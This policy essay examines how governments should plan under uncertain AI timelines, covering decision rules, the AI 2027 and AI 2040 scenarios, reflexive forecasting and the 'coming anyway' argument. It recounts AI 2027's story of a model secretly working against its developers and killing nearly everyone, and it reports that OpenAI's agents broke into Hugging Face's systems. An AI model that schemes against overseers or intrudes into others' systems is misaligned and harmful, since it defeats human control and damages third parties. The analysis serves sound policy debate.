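Regret is the cost of an option minus the cost of the best option in the same future. Staging has a regret of 2 if progress is slow (2 − 0), 1 if progress continues (7 − 6) and 5 in a take-off (13 − 8), so its worst-case regret is 5. This is the lowest of the three options, so a planner who wants to minimise worst-case regret would stage the work, whatever the probability of each future.

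With probabilities, a planner can compare expected costs instead. An option's expected cost is the average of its costs across the possible futures, weighted by the probability of each. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the expected cost of building now is 0.2 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4.

| Probability of slow, continued, take-off | Build now | Wait | Stage the work | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
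| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 | Build now |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.7 | Stage |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | Wait |

Planners who leave out probabilities are therefore still choosing a decision rule, and different rules can lead to different decisions. A planner who minimises the worst-case regret stages the work. One who minimises the worst-case cost builds now, because the worst case is then 8, compared with 13 or 20 for the other options. One who treats the three futures as equally likely also builds now, at an average cost of 6.7.

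Minimising regret also has the weakness that adding an option the planner rejects can change the choice among the others. For example, a fourth option, a programme designed only for a take-off, might cost 9 in the first two futures and 3 in the third. Its worst-case regret is 9, so the planner would reject it. But it lowers the best possible cost in a take-off from 8 to 3, which raises the worst-case regret of staging from 5 to 10, while that of building now stays at 6. Under this rule, the planner should then build now instead of staging. People who know this could change the result by adding proposals to the list.

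Dropping a future can matter just as much. If the government sets slow progress aside, as the health department did, building now is the cheapest option in both remaining futures, so their probabilities don't affect the choice.

Rough probabilities would be enough for planners to do better than this. Suppose they put the chance of a take-off at 10%. With the costs above, building now is cheapest if the chance of slow progress is below 28%, staging is cheapest between 28% and about 53%, and waiting is cheapest above that. Officials who can't agree on an exact figure may still agree on a range. If they can't, they at least know which disagreement to settle. The Government Office for Science could keep its scenarios as they are and publish a rough, dated probability range for each speed of progress.

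### RAND's advice to planners

Sarma and colleagues, much like the British office, recommend using forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for instead of picking one date. They compare this with military planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing how likely either is, because the damage would be so great. The comparison works for emergency plans, which are cheap to write and maintain, but less well for a retraining system or a power line, which costs a lot whether or not anyone needs it.

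They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. A 20% chance of some event is of little use to a minister unless forecasters also estimate how a particular decision would change it. This would help fill a gap in the British scenarios, since an official could ask for the chance of mass unemployment with and without a policy.

The most practical part of their advice is to match each kind of policy to its own kind of evidence.

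| Policy | What should guide it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | What AI can demonstrably do, preferably before its release | Evaluators need access to unreleased models |
| Research, infrastructure and talent | Steady support, whatever the forecasts say | Some infrastructure depends on how much demand arrives |
| Jobs and training | Changes in employment, wages and productivity | The response takes years to set up |

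Evidence of capability justifies security measures because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Capability is much weaker evidence for a jobs policy, as the case of radiologists shows. But the advice on infrastructure is too simple. Ohio's experience with data centres suggests that a grid operator cannot build at a steady pace regardless of demand.

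Sarma and colleagues also tell planners to state in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that start a response automatically, because they think thresholds are hard to specify in advance and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They also point out that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and that policy did not change much after any single one of these.

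The two pieces of advice are compatible if crossing a threshold starts a review but leaves the response open. However, the lack of reaction to past milestones could equally support automatic rules. Nothing happened when AI passed a law exam, probably because hardly anyone had promised to act. A sensible compromise is to automate steps that do little harm if the threshold was badly chosen, such as a review with a deadline or extra money for testing, and let people decide on expensive or irreversible steps.

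Reviews also have to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s, and the British office took more than two years to revise its scenarios. Sarma and colleagues concede that much of the preparation they recommend would come too late on the shortest credible timelines. They also disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, with humans directing and fact-checking. This fits poorly with their advice that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

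### How far ahead to plan

The British scenarios stop at 2030, with short notes on 2040. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) want people to prepare for much stranger developments. They argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that societies would then face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions. They disagree with those who expect this but think people can leave the later problems to AI if it reliably does what its users want, because some of the problems will come before such AI is available to help and some opportunities to solve them will close early.

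In one of their examples, a country with a temporary lead in technology could seize resources in space and turn its lead into lasting dominance. If international law already clearly forbade this, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. A treaty is also easier to agree on before any country is ahead, because the leader has less reason to sign. In such a case, waiting for a trigger fails however quickly governments can respond, because the trigger would be the event that makes agreement impossible.

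The problem is more immediate for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Early technical standards and an American law on websites' liability for what users post still shape the internet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that people have given little thought to the equivalent rules for agents, such as who pays for the harm an agent causes and how to trace its actions to a user. Once millions of businesses have built on one set of rules, changing them will be expensive.

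Acting early can also make a mistake permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect society to need laws on the welfare and rights of digital minds, but they admit that we could easily make grave mistakes in many directions. Nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious, and a rule of one vote per AI would give power to whichever system copied itself fastest. So it matters whether an early rule settles a question or keeps it open. A temporary ban on claiming territory in space would keep the question of ownership open, while a full charter of digital rights would try to settle the question of rights with very little knowledge.

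Seth Lazar's essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, proposes a limit on this kind of planning. Anticipatory ethics means looking for a technology's moral problems early enough to change its design. Lazar thinks it works best within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. Within that range, people can ask what dangers and opportunities a plausible new capability would create without predicting how the rest of the world will change. For instance, if large technology platforms control most AI agents, the agents will tend to increase those companies' power. That risk is a reason to design agents differently, even without a forecast that the companies will come to dominate.

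Lazar expects speculation beyond the horizon to yield few specific recommendations, and thinks it is usually better to wait for evidence. To show that early work can help, he credits researchers who warned about discriminatory algorithms with keeping the harm smaller than people had feared. This is plausible, but nobody can observe how much harm there would have been without the warnings.

Lazar and MacAskill disagree less than this suggests. Lazar suspects that even transformative AI lies within the horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems, come from the same companies and arrive in a world much like ours. Whether the two approaches diverge depends on how much has to change before a problem appears. Questions of liability for AI agents can arise with hardly any new technology, so both approaches support work on them now. The allocation of distant star systems depends on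 machines and governments that do not exist, and it is hard to say what a ministry should do about it this year beyond supporting general rules for space.

For cases in between, Lazar suggests preparing something like standard operating procedures, which people can adapt at short notice. A government could draft emergency powers, a benefits scheme or a liability law and keep revising the draft without passing it. This form of staging costs little and shortens the response time, but it doesn't provide the staff and buildings that a scheme may also need.

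### Saying which parts are assumptions

Officials have to make assumptions about AI however far ahead they look. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) advises them to state those assumptions openly, set out the counterarguments and ask whose interests each assumption serves. If a policy depends on AI continuing to improve, for example, officials should work out what the public would lose if progress flattened. Holland Michel warns that any assumption can become "harmful dogma" when nobody is free to challenge it.

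AI became much more capable after 2023, so the British office's low extreme proved wrong. Officials should therefore ask what happens if AI improves much faster or much more slowly than they expect.

The 2026 scenarios follow some of this advice. An annex states that the futures with high adoption assume AI will be much cheaper than a human worker for the same job, and that the UK will keep its access to foreign models. Elsewhere, the office mixes forecasts into its findings. It says AI is expected to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth, even though the report says it does not make predictions and includes a scenario, Slow Burn, in which AI adds very little to the economy. A department could quote the productivity forecast to justify buying AI and overlook Slow Burn.

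Holland Michel also says the idea that AI development is a race has become entrenched without enough evidence. The competition is real, but its effect on cooperation is less certain. The only British scenario that scores 5 for capability scores 1 for global cooperation. Officials therefore have no scenario in which AI advances very fast and governments work together, and British diplomats would need one to judge what an agreement might achieve.

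The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* makes its assumptions easier to find. It builds five scenarios mainly from two questions, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it, and gives each scenario two endings. It lists the assumptions before each story and dates the events. In Plateau, progress in capability has levelled off further by late 2026. That has not happened, so readers can already set that scenario aside or move its dates back. The British scenarios concentrate on outcomes in 2030 so that they will not go out of date quickly, but this also makes it harder to tell when they are out of date. Each department has to choose its own warning signs, and it would be better for the office to publish a common list with every scenario.

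## AI 2027, AI 2040 and forecasts that change what they predict

The British office left most dates out of its scenarios so that they would last. By contrast, in April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story told largely month by month in which AI overtakes people at every cognitive task before the end of 2027. Its readers include people who could speed up or slow down AI development, so the forecast may itself change the date it predicts. A planner who relies on it needs to know whether it would make that date earlier or later.

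### What the story predicted

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. Each model helps build the next, so progress accelerates. *AI 2027* gives dates for four milestones in the version where the company never slows down.

| Month | Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | Does the best human programmer's work in AI research, faster and cheaply |
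| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all the mental work in AI research |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task |

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its AI coder in March 2027. The copies only quadruple the speed at which the company improves its methods, because it lacks the computing power for more experiments. By September, a better model has raised the speed-up to about 50 times, or roughly a year of normal progress every week. AI 2027 estimates that this progression could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

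China steals one of the models in February, which makes the race closer. Later, staff find signs that the newest model is working against them, and a committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company carries on, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

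### Why they wrote it as a story

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. A concrete story gives critics something definite to disagree with, and more people will read it to the end. The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and when they reached the end they threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

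Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. The authors gave their AI a specific set of goals, for example, although Lifland recalls putting the chance of those goals at perhaps 10% or 20%. But a story that left out everything unlikely would be too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any one month, probably nothing extraordinary will happen, but over 30 months the chance of at least one such event is about 60% (1 − 0.97^30).

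The authors wrote the second ending partly to avoid seeming sure of disaster. They also tried to write one in which the world slows down for much longer, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. That shows something about what they believed, but it is weak evidence that a longer slowdown can't happen.

When the team published AI 2027, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they gave an even chance) were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began and had moved to 2028 by the time they finished. They kept the earlier date because moving the whole story would have taken a lot of work. Lifland says that readers then focused on the exact year more than the team had expected.

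### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two main forecasters' median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures below apply the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that month.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Evidence they gave |
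|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Two models of when AI would automate coding |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Errors in those models, and signs that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the story, and early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished version of the new model |
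| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons, and a boom in coding agents |

Several newspapers overstated how far Kokotajlo's forecast moved in 2025 by comparing his old most likely year with his new median. His median had moved by between two and three years, which is still a lot in nine months.

In April 2026, the forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. An August update moved the forecast dates slightly earlier again.

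The next forecast, in November, predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. It relied mainly on METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speed-up was five months ahead of the story. They also extrapolated from Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI had automated, which pointed to late 2027, and from researchers' own reports of how much AI helped them, which pointed to mid-2028.

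Nine months earlier, the AI 2027 scenario had looked too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. The best score on a standard coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the forecast of $18 billion. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things such as test scores and data-centre construction, and that by the paper's own estimate, the boost AI gave to research was only 17% of the predicted boost.

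The forecast depends most on that boost, so the November estimate matters more than the test scores did. The boost went from far behind schedule to well ahead of it within a year, and part of that swing must come from how hard the boost is to measure.

These revisions would have been very awkward for anyone planning by Kokotajlo's median. In January 2026, that median left just enough time for a five-year project. By November, he and his colleagues thought AI might well beat top experts at virtually everything within 14 months. They deserve credit for publishing each change with its reasons, but a budget can't be tied to a date that moves this much. Planners could make better use of the revisions by treating them as a measure of uncertainty and choosing projects that would still be worth having if the date moved three years either way.

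### Who in government read it

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks. The most senior known reader is US Vice President JD Vance, who told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know and worried that China would carry on if America stopped.

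On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance of AI companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He asked for much more openness about what happens inside the companies. He also wanted them to use less of their computing power for AI research, perhaps 10% instead of the roughly half that OpenAI and Anthropic use now.

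The hearing was a response to a hack, not to the scenario. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted to know why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause. Kokotajlo recommended two measures, and liability was not one of them. The interview and the hearing are good evidence that officials knew about the forecast, but neither shows that anyone made a decision because of it.

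Broader claims of influence are harder to check. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests that claims about AGI were "seemingly one influence" on the Trump administration's deep cuts to the federal bureaucracy. That may be true, but it concerns claims about AGI in general, not *AI 2027* in particular. Lifland thinks many people now entering AI safety came because of the scenario and understand the danger better as a result. He is well placed to notice them, but he can't know how many would have come anyway.

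The clearest effect of one of these forecasts was small. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario that anticipated the spread of models that reason step by step and American controls on chip exports. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI, a company at the centre of the scenario, noticed it and hired him a year later.

### Moore's law as a timetable

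A forecast can change the events it predicts, an effect forecasters call reflexivity. The best-known example comes from computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for a decade, raising the number from about 64 to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades.

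Moore's law held partly because companies used the prediction as a schedule. Making a new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software, all from different firms, and none of them is much use until the others are ready. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps that set out what each part would have to achieve by which year. A firm that made lenses could then invest for a date several years away and expect its customers to be ready. Chipmakers also assumed their rivals would keep to the schedule, so they expected to lose sales if they fell behind. Moore later described his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

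A forecast can become a timetable only for people who are able to do what it predicts. Besides believing the forecast, the industry needed physics that allowed smaller components and customers who kept paying for them. When shrinking components became too difficult and expensive, the industry could not keep up the old pace even with a shared roadmap, and it stopped updating the roadmap in 2016.

AI companies can help bring about what they forecast. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a company hires people and buys chips to meet such a date, its forecast is also a work plan. The announcement then partly reflects the company's intentions, so it isn't fully independent evidence that the date is realistic.

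### When a published forecast can be right

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *p* that something will happen, and people's reactions change the true probability to *f*(*p*). The forecast is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that *p* is a fixed point of *f*.

If people heed a warning, the true chance of the event, *f*(*p*), falls as the published chance, *p*, rises. For example, if *f*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p* and the forecaster publishes zero, nobody takes precautions and the true chance is 60%. If the forecaster publishes 60%, precautions cut the true chance to 30%, and the warning looks like an exaggeration. Only a forecast of 40% is accurate, because it prompts enough precaution to lower the true chance to 40% (the solution to 0.6 − 0.5*p* = *p*).

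In a race, companies and governments try harder when they think the prize is near, so *f* rises with *p*. If *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, the chance is 10% when the published forecast is zero, and the accurate forecast is 50%, the value at which *f*(*p*) = *p*. People's response to the forecast accounts for 40 of those 50 percentage points.

A forecaster who doesn't know *f* might find the right number by trial and error, each time publishing the probability that the previous forecast produced.

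| Forecast | Heeded warning | Race |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 18% |
| Third | 45% | 24% |
| Fourth | 38% | 30% |
| Eventually | 40% | 50% |

In the warning case, the forecast overshoots in both directions before it settles, while in the race case it climbs steadily. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier because of errors in its models and new measurements of AI. Those changes resemble the warning case, but there is no sign that the project's readers had caused what it measured.

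Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can be right even if people react to it, provided that the outcome stays within fixed limits and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Suppose the forecast is a single probability *p*, and *f*(*p*) is the true chance of the event once *p* is published. At *p* = 0, the true chance can't be lower than the forecast, and at *p* = 1 it can't be higher. If *f* has no jumps, *f*(*p*) must therefore equal *p* for at least one *p* from 0 to 1.

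However, institutions often respond to forecasts in jumps. Suppose a government acts only if the published chance of a disaster is above 50%, and that acting cuts the true chance from 70% to 20%. Any forecast above 50% then lowers the true chance to 20%, while any other forecast leaves it at 70%, so no published number can be accurate. A rule that takes effect when a forecast crosses a threshold can therefore make honest forecasting impossible, which is a good reason to tie triggers to things people can observe.

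Several different forecasts can also be accurate. Suppose a race's chance of success is 10% when the published forecast is 30% or less, 90% when it is 70% or more, and rises linearly in between. Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% would each be correct if published. The 50% forecast is fragile, because a small change in either direction leads people further away from it. Whoever publishes first may therefore help determine the outcome, and could later point to a perfect forecasting record.

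### Accuracy and good outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, extended this reasoning to machine learning. For example, a bank's prediction of who will default affects who gets a loan and on what terms. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *stable* if it is the best one for the world it has produced. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable prediction if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the simple cases above, where *f* is a straight line and the error is squared, the slope must lie between −1 and 1. The slopes of −0.5 and 0.8 are both in this range, so both columns of the table settle down.

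They distinguish a stable prediction from an *optimal* one, which has the lowest error after people react to it. In the race, the stable forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25. Publishing 0% produces a true chance of 10%, and publishing 100% produces a true chance of 90%, so both forecasts have an expected squared error of only 0.10. If the race ends in catastrophe, one of these two forecasts makes the world far more dangerous than the other, even though they get the same score.

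A forecaster therefore can't use accuracy to decide what to publish when the forecast changes the outcome. Exaggerating the warning would even do some good, because publishing 100% would cut the true chance to 10%. But that works only while people trust the forecaster, and they would stop reacting after a few false alarms.

A conditional forecast avoids much of the problem. Someone who says "60% if nobody takes precautions and 10% if everybody does" doesn't have to guess how readers will respond, and readers can see how much depends on what they do. Lifland and colleagues partly do this by assuming no deliberate slowdown. If governments took Kokotajlo's advice and AI research slowed down, his 50% for the end of 2028 might well prove too high, which would be a success.

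### Does AI 2027 feed the race?

Critics say that the scenario makes the race it warns about more likely, which in the terms above means that *f* slopes upwards. The argument has some force, because in the story a lead of a few months over China matters a great deal, Washington focuses on winning, and Chinese approaches about a treaty fail. Even in the better ending, America pauses for only a few months. An official could easily conclude that the sensible response is to go faster, and Vance's worry about a one-sided pause is close to that.

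The authors answer that they were trying to be accurate. They write in the introduction that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and they say they have no desire to hype AI. They added the hopeful ending and wanted readers to argue about how to steer towards a better future. Since then they have openly called for a slowdown.

That reply settles what they intended, but a forecast can start a race whatever its author wanted. If *f* slopes upwards, an accurate forecast does as much damage as a careless one. The better defence is that the race was already under way. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years before *AI 2027* appeared, and American officials had treated most new technologies as a contest with China for about a decade. Vance would probably have given the same answer about China without reading Kokotajlo. Some readers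 thought it an achievement that a vice president had discussed a pause at all.

The revisions offer another, rougher test. If companies had been setting their pace by this group's forecasts, they should have eased off a little when the group moved its dates towards 2030 during 2025, but investment kept growing and AI research sped up. The scenario probably did little to drive the companies, which have much stronger commercial reasons to race. It may have done more to persuade officials. Warnings and excitement push officials in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

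### From prediction to recommendation

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*. In their launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say it describes what they think should happen, not what will, though they consider it plausible enough to aim for. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. They also make all AI research public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and deliberately enter a state called "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

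The two scenarios therefore treat the same decision differently. *AI 2027* predicts that American diplomats will let the chance of a treaty pass, while *AI 2040* shows the two governments signing one because it recommends that they do so. An official can still reject that recommendation, but has to treat the refusal as a choice, because "this is how these things go" is a much harder reply to make to a recommendation than to a prediction.

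The authors also take on more responsibility with a plan than with a prediction, which they had to defend only as likely. They must also justify the plan's drawbacks, such as ten years without the medicines that superintelligence might have produced, and its dangers, such as giving every country the latest research. They accept this responsibility. They argue that most policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed story in which they succeed, and they chose to test their own this way before anyone else's.

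*AI 2040* is in one respect harder to check than *AI 2027*, whose first predictions the group could grade after ten months. The group says it is recommending Plan A and predicting its effects. If the two governments never make the deal, nobody will be able to check those conditional predictions, which make up much of *AI 2040*.

The plan also depends on political assumptions that are not fully stated. One reader, commenting on the launch post, points out that it requires American leaders to see AI by 2028 as a race to superintelligence that they can settle only by agreement with China. The reader also asks why a government that believed this would leave the technology with private companies instead of taking them over. However carefully the later steps are worked out, the plan is fragile because it needs presidents to think like AI researchers.

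The group published a story in which a deal arrives "in the nick of time" in 2029. Four months later, it forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027, which would make the deal about two years too late. Lifland and colleagues now want the whole industry to pause first and governments to negotiate afterwards. A recommendation, unlike a prediction, can still hold after its date changes if the people making it are willing to reorder the steps.

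### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known alternative, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will stay in control of AI and that its effects will take decades. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet. New methods have to become products, and organisations then have to change how they work before they gain much. Each step can go only so fast, and safety rules slow adoption most where mistakes would be most serious.

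Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to measures designed for one particular future. Resilience means being able to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Governments could require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, hire technical experts, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and support competition. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of the few made a mistake. They also argue that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too poorly founded to justify drastic policies.

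The Knight essay is harsher about forecasts of AGI, calling them "more liable to confuse smart people" than to guide public action. It compares AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also condense a complicated world into something people can manage, and recommends studying AI's effects as they happen. This is good advice for a ministry that wants to know how AI is affecting its own staff, but it is less helpful where a response takes years to build, because anyone who waits to see the effects will start late.

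In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with three *AI 2027* authors for the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until something like full AGI exists, and that if such a system did arrive soon, the result would not be normal at all. They disagreed mainly about whether such a system will arrive soon. They also agreed that most existing tests would soon be too easy for AI, even though it would still fail at some everyday tasks.

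Progress since then has weakened part of the "normal technology" view. AI has solved a famous problem in mathematics and, judging by METR's estimate, AI research itself may have begun to move faster than the usual limits allow. The argument about adoption has held up much better. Radiologists are still in short supply, and only about a quarter of British firms used AI by mid-2026. AI research can speed up while adoption elsewhere stays slow, because the research takes place inside a few companies that don't need permission from a hospital or regulator to automate their own work.

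That gap matters for resilience as well. Narayanan and Kapoor present resilience as an approach that works under uncertainty, and much of it does. But defences need time to adapt, and in *AI 2027* only nine months separate the superhuman coder from superintelligence. No government could hire and train a new inspectorate in that time. Anyone who relies on resilience alone is therefore forecasting that change will be gradual. Plan A, on the other hand, would impose heavy controls on a technology that may need far lighter ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such controls create their own dangers.

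Some measures make sense now despite the disagreement about dates. The joint article supports transparency, audits and governments that can track what AI companies are doing, and it warns against a secret acceleration of AI research. Transparency was also Kokotajlo's first request to the Senate. People need it to find out which harms are real if they expect decades of gradual change, or to know whether a superhuman AI researcher already exists if they expect one next year.

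## The argument that powerful AI is coming anyway

Lifland and colleagues want the whole AI industry to slow down. For years, the leading companies answered such requests by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it.

Sam Altman made this argument to Elon Musk in May 2015, seven months before they and several others founded OpenAI. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was "going to happen anyway", someone other than Google should do it first. Dario Amodei later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which describes its strategy as a "calculated bet" in the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have developers focused on safety leading AI development than leave that position to others.

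The argument has three premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. If we abstain, that will change very little.
3. If we take part, we can make the result safer.

Amodei relies on all of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he adds that Anthropic's founders expected the overall risk from AI to be lower with their company than without it.

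### Building it, and building it this fast

The claim that someone will build powerful AI is a capability forecast, and a fairly safe one now that several companies in two countries are within months of one another. But it does not specify when this will happen or how the builders will train, test and release their systems. A company that uses the claim to justify a launch next spring is relying on a much less certain forecast, that someone else would launch an equally dangerous system at about the same time.

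Amodei partly accepts this distinction. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. That includes how fast they build it. Yet his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opens by comparing governments to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, while AI advances at "a lightning pace". If governments are too slow for AI, they can speed up or AI can slow down, and by September Amodei was asking for AI to slow down.

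People have been wrong about what a rival would build. Many scientists joined the project to build the first atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed, and the project could by then continue without the fear that had started it.

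States and scientists have also restrained technologies that others could have built, with mixed results.

| Technology | What people agreed | Who could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Biologists paused some experiments until they had safety rules | Colleagues and public funders in a small field | The pause held for about seven months, then work resumed under rules |
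| Nuclear weapons, from 1968 | Most states promised not to build them | International inspectors | Nine states have them, not the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | States banned them | Nobody | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Chemical weapons, from 1997 | States banned them and promised to destroy their stocks | International inspectors | States had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

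Restraint held up better where outsiders could check it, although four cases are far too few to prove that inspection was the reason. Frontier AI has some of the features that made nuclear weapons controllable, because few organisations can build it and they need huge data centres full of specialised chips. But unlike warheads, it can earn its developers money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic has been talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion as it prepares to sell shares. Developers also need less computing power each year for the same capability, so inspectors who count chips will learn less over time.

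None of the agreements ended a technology for good, but Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make AI reliably do what people intend.

### The weapons scientist's excuse

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the claim that abstaining changes nothing. His example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover finds this argument hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. But the same argument would excuse a hired killer, since someone else would take that job too.

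Glover's main reply is that the scientist has overlooked some consequences of refusing. A person who turns the job down can look for more useful research, which the next candidate might not have done. A refusal on principle may also influence colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these effects are not always enough to justify refusing. A scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might do more good by accepting.

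The argument that powerful AI is coming anyway is a much weaker excuse for the head of a leading AI company than for one of its junior engineers, because many more people would notice if the company changed course. If Anthropic stopped training new models and explained why, legislators and its rivals' employees would hear about it.

Glover also describes two ways a contribution can seem too small to matter. An extra vote changes nothing unless the election is almost tied. A person who runs a heater during a power shortage, however, may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, a real harm even though nobody notices it. To show why such harms count, he imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all of them go hungry. Glover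 concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, and he calls this the principle of divisibility.

Whether anyone ever builds powerful AI is more like the election, because if five companies can build it and one drops out, it still gets built. The pace of AI is more like the beans, because a single company can change it. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that brings the whole industry forward by a month is responsible for that month, even if nobody can identify the day on which it made the difference.

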